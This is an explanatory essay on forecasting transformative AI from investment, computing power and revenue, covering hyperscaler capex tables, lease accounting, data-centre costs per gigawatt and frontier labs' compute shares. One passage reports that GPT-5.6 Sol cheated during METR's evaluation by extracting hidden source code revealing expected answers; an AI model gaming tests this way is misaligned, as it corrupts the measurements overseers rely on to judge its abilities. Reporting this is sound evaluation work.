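# Forecasting transformative AI from investment, computing power and revenue

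## Forecasting from money and forecasting from research

Forecasters of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) try to predict when AI systems will match people across most kinds of work, or when they will transform the economy. They use two main approaches. A research-based forecast starts from what models can do in tests, how fast their scores are rising, what researchers expect and which abilities still seem to be missing. An investment-based forecast starts from what firms spend on chips and data centres, how much computing power that buys, what customers pay for AI products and how investors value the companies.

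The second approach used to have little revenue to work with. At the start of 2024, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of about $2.1 billion a year. By August 2026 the rate was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. These figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. Customers who pay such sums are presumably getting something for them, so a forecaster who distrusts laboratory tests may prefer to use revenue. It is less clear that revenue can predict when advanced AI will arrive any better than research progress can. Part of the difficulty is agreeing on what would count as arrival.

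### What would count as arrival

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and gave several ways a system could qualify. For example, it could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, or it could do all the work of human scientists in developing another technology that transforms the world. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps because it sounds so similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution". Karnofsky meant the original industrial revolution, which he counts, like the coming of agriculture, as a permanent change in the nature of civilisation.

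Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, defines it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the looser term. A system that was brilliant at designing experiments and poor at much else could transform the economy without being AGI. AGI could also exist inside one company for a while before it had any effect on the economy.

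For this reason Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists, products use it, and effects show up in productivity, jobs or national security. The gaps between stages can be long for general-purpose technologies, which spread across most of the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions, as steam and electricity did. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so electricity's lag may be a poor guide to AI's. Still, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts from research and from money also tend to track different stages, since test scores measure what a model can do and revenue reflects what people have put to use.

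### How research-based forecasts work

Many research-based forecasts begin by asking experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In a similar survey a year earlier, the date was 2060. When asked in the 2023 survey about the full automation of labour, respondents gave a median answer of 2116. Slow deployment might explain some of this 69-year gap, but probably not all of it, and Sarma and colleagues list the gap as an effect of how the questions were framed.

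Narrower questions leave less room for this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a spring 2026 survey that asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at prediction, answered 2028, and the public answered 2037. When the survey opened, the best model could do 1.5-hour tasks at that success rate.

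Questions like that one depend on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and trends in benchmark scores are also a common basis for forecasts. The eight-hour question uses the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, explains the calculation in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. A forecaster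 can extend that trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a length that seems to matter.

As models approach full marks on a single benchmark, their scores no longer distinguish between them. To get around this, Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale and gives more weight to the most informative ones. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

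The remaining input to a forecast is a list of what AI still cannot do. Karnofsky thought survey answers were mostly off the cuff and found little in the trends, so in 2016 he reviewed recent progress with three AI researchers and tried to list the main technical problems left to solve. He concluded that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Others are more pessimistic about the remaining problems. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whose views Sarma and colleagues summarise, argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and the capacity to plan, and that human-level AI needs a different design. Such arguments address the technical problems directly, which trend lines do not, but they are hard to turn into forecasts because nobody knows how many years a missing ability will take to develop.

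### The loop behind investment-based forecasts

An investment-based forecast needs some reason to think that money and capability move together. The usual reason is a feedback loop in which capital buys compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models) and more compute makes models more capable. More capable models then earn more revenue, and that revenue, or the prospect of it, attracts more capital.

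| Link in the loop | What happens | Signals at this link |
|---|---|---|
| Capital to compute | Firms buy chips, servers, buildings and power equipment | Capital expenditure, chip sales, data-centre capacity |
| Compute to capability | Developers train and run larger models with better methods | Training compute, effective compute, ECI, time horizon |
| Capability to revenue | Customers pay for AI products | Run-rate revenue |
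| Revenue to capital | Firms and investors decide how much more to commit | Spending plans, funding rounds, share prices |

Capital expenditure (capex) is money a firm spends on long-lived assets, such as those in the first row. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few firms that run very large cloud data centres. These are chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that gets the same result from half the computation doubles it. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, points out that "the same result" has no meaning until someone picks a measure of capability. A forecast based on spending and effective compute therefore already relies on a benchmark from research.

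Epoch AI has turned the loop into a full economic model. In *GATE* (2025), investment adds to effective compute, which automates tasks that people now do. Automation then raises output, which leaves more to invest. The loop therefore runs through the whole economy, not only through the finances of AI companies. The model assumes that only compute and better algorithms drive capability. Epoch AI warns that the results depend on such assumptions and are not its own predictions, and that the general pattern deserves more trust than the numbers.

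Other forecasts of this kind are much simpler. Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* notes that if revenue growth continued without slowing, remote work would be fully automated in about ten years. Its author thinks this is only about 30% likely.

The loop can fail at any link. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines the link from compute to capability. Training compute and time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. The paper combines this fact with a model in which investment in compute also produces better algorithms, and derives that growth in time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. Slower growth in compute would then delay progress. Under OpenAI's projection of its own compute, models reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. But the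 proportionality comes from the model, and many other explanations could fit the two steady trends. The model also excludes the possibility that AI keeps speeding up its own progress through software alone, and the paper describes its experimental support as limited.

Later in the cycle, customers may not pay enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that computing for the largest training runs costs about $500 million and will cost $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation, while many businesses are struggling to adopt AI. If revenue falls short, companies may cut back sharply. Growth in training compute, which has been about fivefold a year, would then slow, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that revenue is a "singularly important metric" of AI capability, since compute can keep growing exponentially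 only while revenue grows fast enough to justify the cost. That seems right over the long run but is less certain over a few years, because investors can pay for compute in the hope of future revenue.

### Five tests for a signal

The AI Futures Project uses signals of both kinds to forecast the Automated Coder, the milestone at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Its August 2026 update estimates the date from the time horizon, revenue and coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's programmers. Uplift gets the most weight because it has the clearest threshold for the milestone. The time horizon is easier to measure than uplift, and it measures coding ability more directly than revenue does. These comparisons suggest judging a signal by how accurately it can be measured and how closely it is connected to the event. A forecaster also has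 reason to ask how much lead time the signal gives, whether it is distorted, and whether it adds anything to the other signals.

The time horizon has become hard to measure accurately. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these as a robust measurement, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Choices in the analysis also matter more now. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' results by up to 20%. Revenue figures are flawed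 too. You and Bye note that when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic books the full price and OpenAI only its share, which inflates Anthropic's figure by comparison. But a bookkeeping rule seems unlikely to change total revenue more than twentyfold, as the treatment of cheating did for the time horizon.

The early stages of the loop give forecasters the most lead time. Firms pay for data centres before using them to train models, so capital spending is an early sign of future computing power. Revenue gives the least lead time because a firm must first build a product and find buyers. Expert surveys look decades further ahead than either, but they aren't based on a measured quantity.

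A signal can be accurate and early but only loosely connected to the event being forecast. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, since its tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It is equally unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI. Revenue also rises both because models improve and because more people use existing ones. You and Bye expect it would keep growing for some time even if AI progress stopped tomorrow.

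Unlike ordinary error, distortion occurs when someone gains by changing the number. Developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the ECI inherits this weakness. Spending is harder to fake, but it does not always reflect a belief about AI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a firm may invest because it fears what would happen if a rival got there first, and that the biggest investors are often the companies making the boldest claims about timelines.

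Indicators that agree may not be independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. A dozen rising benchmarks therefore provide much less evidence than a dozen independent measures would. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the acceleration in 2024, visible in both the ECI and the time horizon, may come from a flaw the two measures share. Spending, compute and revenue also feed one another, so they would rise together in a boom whether or not AGI was near. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was struck that uplift, revenue and the time horizon all gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became somewhat more confident as a result. Some extra confidence is fair, but he supplied the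 guesses behind all three estimates and ran them through one model, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured what they already believed.

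## Measuring what is being spent

Capital spending gives forecasters more warning than revenue does, and public companies have to report it. Five firms account for most spending on AI infrastructure, so a forecaster can build a fairly complete series from their filings. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) builds one for 2022 to 2027 and uses it to estimate how far AI will raise productivity.

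Each firm reports its capex in the cash-flow statement of the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta call it "purchases of property and equipment", Microsoft calls it "additions to property and equipment" and Oracle calls it "capital expenditures". These figures form the historical part of the series. For the current year, the forecaster uses each company's guidance (its own spending forecast), taking the midpoint of any range. Four of the firms publish guidance with their results, while Microsoft gives it only on calls with analysts. No firm had issued a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year from signed leases, customer contracts and recent quarterly spending.

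| Capex, $ billions | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 | – |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 | 3.4% |

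Spending was flat until 2023, and on these figures it more than triples between 2024 and 2026. In 2026 it equals almost 14% of US private fixed investment, up from 3.3% in 2022.

The 2027 row deserves much less trust than the others because its figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates, not company plans. For Oracle, they project capex of about $68 billion in one fiscal year and $85 billion to $95 billion in the next, and say that averaging the two gives about $105 billion for calendar 2027. The average is actually about $80 billion, though the error changes the five-firm total by only 2%.

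### The third quarter of 2026

Spending in 2026 is now expected to exceed the table's forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tallies spending by every hyperscaler in the table except Oracle. The four spent just over $210 billion from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier: Amazon $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion, Microsoft $45.2 billion and Meta $34.9 billion. Their guidance for the full year totals $720 billion to $740 billion, compared with $690 billion for those four in the table. Adding Oracle's $65 billion would bring the five-firm total to about $795 billion.

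The companies have not given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend $1 trillion, which is close to Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $985 billion. The two forecasts do little to confirm each other, because both extend the same recent growth and rely on the same companies' statements.

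Even this simple update mixes two measures. Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon includes finance leases, while Amazon's guidance of about $220 billion for the year covers only cash spending, so subtracting the first from the second would give the wrong fourth-quarter figure.

### Leases and fiscal years

Mismatches like this are common because managers, not accounting rules, define "capital expenditure" (capex), and their definitions differ. Leases cause the largest discrepancies. Accountants treat a finance lease much like a purchase and an operating lease much like rent. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capex on the day the lease begins and excludes operating leases.

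The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported Microsoft's capex for July to September 2025 as $34.9 billion. Wachter and Wachter give $19.4 billion for the same quarter, taken from the cash-flow statement. They say this cash line includes finance leases, but Microsoft's own figures suggest it does not. According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), capex in the latest quarter was $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases, and cash paid for property and equipment was $39.4 billion. (The leases and cash payments do not add up exactly to capex because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another.) The table therefore probably understates Microsoft's past capex as the company defines it.

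A change in lease accounting can also look like a change of plan. In April 2026 Microsoft expected capex of roughly $190 billion for the calendar year. In July Microsoft (2026) lengthened the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. Under the accounting rules, that makes many of its future leases operating leases rather than finance leases, and operating leases do not count as capex. Guidance fell to about $175 billion, although the company said its plans were otherwise the same. In October it fell to about $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The $20 billion drop therefore reflected accounting and late deliveries, not a loss of confidence in AI.

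Switching from fiscal to calendar years distorts the growth rate, which matters more to a forecast than any single total. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May. Wachter and Wachter use those fiscal years up to 2025 and calendar years after that, so their 2026 growth rate for these two firms covers about a year and a half. The paper's quarterly figures allow a rough correction. On a calendar basis, Microsoft's cash spending in 2025 was about $83 billion instead of $65 billion, and Oracle's was about $34 billion instead of $21 billion. That raises the five-firm total for 2025 to roughly $413 billion and cuts the forecast growth for 2026 from 98% to about 83%.

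### What the total leaves in and leaves out

Some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also buys warehouses and delivery equipment, and only about two-thirds of its third-quarter capex went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). None of the five firms reports an AI-only figure. A crude correction is to treat the $155 billion they spent in 2022 as ordinary spending and subtract it from later totals. That leaves $226 billion for 2025 and $600 billion for 2026. The adjusted total is smaller but grows faster, by a factor of more than two and a half in one year, while the unadjusted total doubles. This correction relies on two doubtful assumptions: that ordinary spending has not changed since 2022, and that none of the 2022 spending was for AI.

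The GDP shares compare the companies' reported worldwide spending with the US economy alone. A data centre built in Ireland raises the ratio without adding to US output, and so does a server made in Taiwan, since GDP excludes imports. The 2.4% for 2026 therefore shows how large the spending is relative to the US economy, but it does not mean that AI investment makes up 2.4% of US production.

The table omits five other firms that Wachter and Wachter count as owners of AI data centres: Elon Musk's xAI and the specialist cloud companies CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda. They spent about $17 billion in 2024 and $41 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is about $95 billion. CoreWeave accounts for $21.5 billion of the 2025 figure, including equipment its suppliers financed. A forecaster can add these sums without double counting, because a hyperscaler that rents computing from CoreWeave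 books the rent as a running cost, not as capex. But adding spending by Hut 8 and Applied Digital could count some of it twice, because they lease out data centres under contracts that may already appear in a tenant's capex.

Oracle's figure is too low for a different reason. Under many of its large AI contracts, customers pay for the chips in advance or supply their own, and Oracle's capex excludes that equipment. Wachter and Wachter estimate that when the build-out peaks, the computing hardware going into Oracle's data centres could be worth 1.3 to 2 times what Oracle reports. The data company FactSet estimated in July that hyperscaler spending in 2026 would be about $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026).

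Chinese companies are absent. Alibaba and Tencent are listed and publish their capital spending, so adding them would mostly take effort. Private developers are harder to add. Heninger and Kidd (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, found only one figure for the developer DeepSeek's funding, $420 million from the hedge fund that owns it, in a US congressional report. Omitting Chinese companies may not matter much when forecasting when American firms will reach some milestone, but it matters a good deal when forecasting when anyone will.

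Heninger and Kidd instead track the capital that AI developers have raised. By September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, Anthropic $30 billion and xAI $22 billion, and these totals were growing by a factor of 2.2 to 3.5 a year. This measure is more directly tied to the companies that train the leading models, but adding it to hyperscaler capex would count some spending twice. When OpenAI rents servers from Microsoft, its investors' money helps pay for equipment already included in Microsoft's capex.

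Finally, prices have risen. Of the $190 billion that Microsoft planned in April, it attributed about $25 billion, or 13%, to more expensive components. Meta gave component prices as one reason for raising its guidance by $10 billion the same month. If higher prices accounted for the same share at all four firms in Fitzgerald's tally, about $95 billion of this year's guidance would buy no additional computing power. This is only an illustration, because the other firms have not published a comparable figure. But a forecast that converts dollars into compute without first removing these price rises will overestimate how many chips AI developers have bought.

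### From announcement to operating capacity

Capex records money already spent, so forecasters look further ahead by tracking projects that have been announced, contracted or started construction. Projects at earlier stages give more warning of future spending, but they are also more likely to shrink, be delayed or be dropped.

Stargate shows how much announced, committed and actual spending can differ. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX announced the venture and said they intended to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Firm commitments come one phase at a time. Wachter and Wachter cite a joint venture for Stargate's second phase, with Crusoe as a partner, that had a total commitment of $15 billion, of which it had raised $11.6 billion in debt and equity. They estimate from press reports, because Crusoe is private, that the company's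 total capital spending for 2025, including projects other than Stargate, was about $4 billion.

So the announced amount was more than thirty times the commitment for this phase, which was nearly four times what the builder spent in a year. These ratios don't show how much of Stargate has been built, because it has other phases and other companies pay for part of it. Measuring that would mean counting the power capacity in use at each site. But a forecaster who added $500 billion to the series in January 2025 would have been counting money that the backers had mostly not yet raised, and would have counted some of it twice, once as Stargate and again as Oracle's capex.

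Fundraising announcements can also include money that a company has not yet received. OpenAI announced a $40 billion round in March 2025 that looked well above its earlier trend. It received only $10 billion immediately. The other $30 billion was due by the end of the year, and $20 billion of that depended on the company restructuring. Heninger and Kidd dated each part by when it would arrive, which put OpenAI's fundraising back on trend.

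Contracts are better evidence because breaking them costs money. Microsoft's commitments on leases that had not yet begun, mostly for data centres, rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026, with start dates running into fiscal 2031. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion in March 2026 to $924 billion in September. Its guidance for 2026 capex has risen only about $20 billion since January, so if the two commitment totals cover the same kinds of purchase, nearly all of the new obligations are for later years. Some contracted capacity will never appear in the buyer's capex as construction spending. For example, Meta has agreed to invest 20% of the $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029.

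Suppliers can also fall behind on contracts, as Microsoft's outside suppliers did this autumn, and firms keep more freedom to change their spending than the totals imply. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that if demand weakened, the company could slow its purchases of chips, which are the largest part of its spending and have fairly short lead times. Construction is a firmer sign than a contract, but a finished data centre can't train models until it has chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking and the rest into data centres. The spending on data centres is the better guide to capacity further in the future.

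Computing power exists only once capacity is operating. Some firms now report this capacity in gigawatts of electrical power. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) notes that Microsoft and AWS each added a gigawatt or more in the last quarter of 2025, and that Microsoft added another between April and June 2026. These figures are a useful check on dollar figures because lease accounting and memory prices do not affect them. However, they include ordinary cloud computing, and the chips that run on a gigawatt can vary greatly.

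The right data series depends on the question. Estimates of the compute available over the next year should use operating gigawatts and chip spending adjusted for price rises. Estimates for two to four years ahead should use signed leases, purchase commitments and construction, with an allowance for delay. Company guidance is the best series for judging what executives expect, provided it includes all leases and every revision is checked for a change in accounting. Comparisons with the whole economy should use the broadest calendar-year total, including specialist cloud firms. All of these measures should exclude announced projects until someone has financed them.

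## Turning spending into computing power and capability

A forecaster with a reliable total for capital spending still has to estimate how much AI progress it will produce. The money buys data centres and chips, but only some of the chips go to the developers of the most advanced models. Those developers use some of their chips to serve customers and the rest for training and research, which may or may not produce better models. Published estimates differ at every step, and one mistake at the first step triples the answer.

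### What a gigawatt costs

The industry measures data centres by the electrical power they can draw. The $755 billion that the five hyperscalers were forecast to spend in 2026 would buy about 60 gigawatts at $12.5 billion per gigawatt, or about 19 gigawatts at $40 billion. Wachter and Wachter use the lower cost and mention the higher one in a footnote, as though the two were competing estimates of the same cost.

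The two figures probably measure different things. The lower one comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a gigawatt costs "on the order of $10-15 billion a year". The footnote leaves out "a year". Amodei's figure is the price of using a gigawatt for one year, whereas capex is a one-time payment for equipment that lasts several years. OpenAI's spending supports the annual reading. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. If its capacity averaged 1.25 gigawatts, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt for the year.

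The $40 billion is a building cost. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates per gigawatt range from $25 billion to $47 billion. S&P Global gives $25 billion to $30 billion for September 2025, while Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects $47 billion for Nvidia's newest chips (Wccftech, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Epoch AI has published two estimates, $38 billion in *The finances of AI* and $44 billion in its guide to the largest data centres.

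| Source | Cost per gigawatt | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | $25–30 billion | Building | Excludes custom AI chips |
| Epoch AI, cost model | $38 billion | Building | Nvidia servers, networking, buildings and substations |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | $41 billion | Building | $28 billion of computing equipment, $11 billion of buildings, $2 billion of power connections |
| Epoch AI, data-centre guide | $44 billion | Building | $30 billion of computing equipment, $14 billion of everything else, including land |
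| Foxconn | Up to $47 billion | Building | Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips; excludes electricity |
| Epoch AI, cost model | $8.5 billion | Annual | Building cost spread over the life of the assets, plus running costs |
| Amodei | $10–15 billion | Annual | Not itemised |

Epoch AI's cost model estimates both the upfront and the annual cost of the same data centre. The annual cost includes 24% of the price of servers and networking and 13% of the price of buildings, to cover wear and a return for investors. If about $24 billion of the $38 billion upfront cost goes on equipment and $14 billion on buildings, these shares are $5.8 billion and $1.8 billion. Running costs add $0.9 billion, for a total of $8.5 billion. The annual cost is about $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. A developer that rents must also cover the cloud provider's profit.

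At a building cost of about $40 billion per gigawatt, the 60-gigawatt figure is wrong. Subtracting 2022 spending as a rough allowance for ordinary business leaves $600 billion for AI, enough to build 15 gigawatts. Amodei's own guess was that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026. The mistake affects Wachter and Wachter's comparisons with other people's forecasts of power capacity, but not their growth estimates, which they derive from dollars. In their most extreme scenario, AI firms own $12.8 trillion of capital, which Wachter and Wachter convert to 1,020 gigawatts. At $40 billion per gigawatt, it would be about 320.

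### From gigawatts to chips

Because the chips a gigawatt powers vary so much, Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents instead. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts, or about 0.6 million per gigawatt. The site cost $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt, so it had both a lower cost and less computing power per gigawatt than OpenAI's capacity.

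At OpenAI's ratio, 15 gigawatts would hold about 13 million H100-equivalents. Chip sales suggest a much larger number. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they will sell another 32 million. Part of the gap comes from buyers outside the five hyperscalers, and part from newer chips that do more per watt than those OpenAI had in 2025. Where sales data exist, counting chips is better than inferring their number from dollars and gigawatts. Estimating from dollars is still useful for future years, which have no sales data yet.

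The growth rate of the chip stock matters more than its size. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips began to ship. Hyperscaler capex has grown about 70% a year and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which together imply a similar growth rate of 2.2-fold a year.

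Operations per second understate growth in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips account for most of the difference. Running an agent depends heavily on memory, which a count of operations leaves out. Epoch AI calculates from memory supply that the chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models. The fivefold range shows how rough such conversions are, even when the number of chips is fairly well known.

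### Construction delays

In *AI in 2026*, the venture investor David Cahn (2025) estimates that an average AI data centre takes roughly two years to build. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei allows one to two years to build and reserve one. The largest sites can go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Quartz (2026) reported that xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was on course to reach a gigawatt in 12 months. But connecting a site to the grid can take several years, as Van Nieuwerburgh notes, and even a builder with money and chips can do little to speed up the utility's work.

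How soon capex becomes compute depends on what it buys. Money spent on land and foundations in 2026 may not support a training run until 2028. Epoch AI assumes that fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network takes another 150 days after the roof is on. Chips delivered to a finished building start running much sooner. CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some capex adds no computing in the year it appears, because it pays for power contracts and upkeep.

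Cahn predicted that 2026 would be a year of delays because makers of chips, generators and cooling units had not expanded as fast as their customers' budgets. He suggested watching for hyperscalers storing new chips in warehouses. This is a useful test because chip sales would keep rising for a while even as operating compute fell behind. Even a normal lag between sale and use changes estimates of operating compute. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 if chips start running one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

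### The share that frontier developers use

Less than half of this computing goes to the laboratories building the most advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30%. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, but much of it runs advertising, recommendations and Google's cloud business, so their frontier laboratories may together account for 15%. That brings the five laboratories' share to between 35% and 45%, or up to 50% with the compute that cloud companies use to serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. The rest probably goes to smaller language-model developers and other uses, such as AI for images, robotics and biology.

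The leading developers are taking a growing share of the world's compute. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, much faster than hyperscaler capex, so frontier compute can grow faster than total AI spending for a few years. Epoch AI illustrates the limit with a case in which two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. From then on, their growth would depend on how many chips the world makes, and to keep quadrupling they would need capex to more than double every year. A forecaster who extends today's frontier growth into the 2030s has to assume that capex will grow that fast, because the developers' share can't exceed 100%.

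Developers also have to divide their compute between improving models and running them for customers (inference). Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI devoted about a quarter of its compute spending in 2024 to inference. Amodei used an even split when explaining the economics to Patel, though he stressed that the numbers were stylised. He reasoned that a company has to serve customers to earn revenue for its next data centre, and has to keep training models so that its product doesn't soon become outdated.

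The split between research and inference also depends on how actual demand compares with what developers expected when they ordered the compute, a year or more ahead. If demand is higher than expected, inference takes up chips intended for research, and if it is lower, researchers get the surplus. A jump in revenue can therefore mean less compute for research in the short run, even though it pays for more later.

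Together, these estimates give a rough range for the research capacity that 2026 spending will buy. The table's lowest research share, 40%, is an assumption for a year of strong customer demand.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related capex in 2026 | $600 billion | $600 billion | $600 billion |
| Building cost per gigawatt | $47 billion | $40 billion | $32 billion |
| Capacity bought | 13 GW | 15 GW | 19 GW |
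| Share used by the five frontier developers | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Part of that share used for training and research | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Capacity for training and research | 1.8 GW | 3.0 GW | 7.0 GW |

The highest result is about four times the lowest. With annual costs removed from the first step, the greatest uncertainty is how developers divide their compute between research and customers, which they rarely disclose. The table also applies the shares of existing compute to new capacity. Frontier developers are growing faster than everyone else, so their share of new capacity is probably larger than their share of existing compute.

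### From compute to capability

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and calls this a major driver of better performance. But returns diminish. Amodei describes them as logarithmic, meaning that each multiplication of compute by the same factor brings the same improvement, so each step costs more than the last. In his example, a company that raises its research share from 50% to 70% can train a model with 1.4 times the compute, but the model is only slightly better.

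Errors in the earlier steps therefore shift a forecast surprisingly little. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 1.4 shifts the forecast by about two and a half months. The fourfold range in the table corresponds to about ten months, and confusing $12.5 billion with $40 billion shifts the forecast by about nine. Errors in the growth rate are much more serious because they compound each year.

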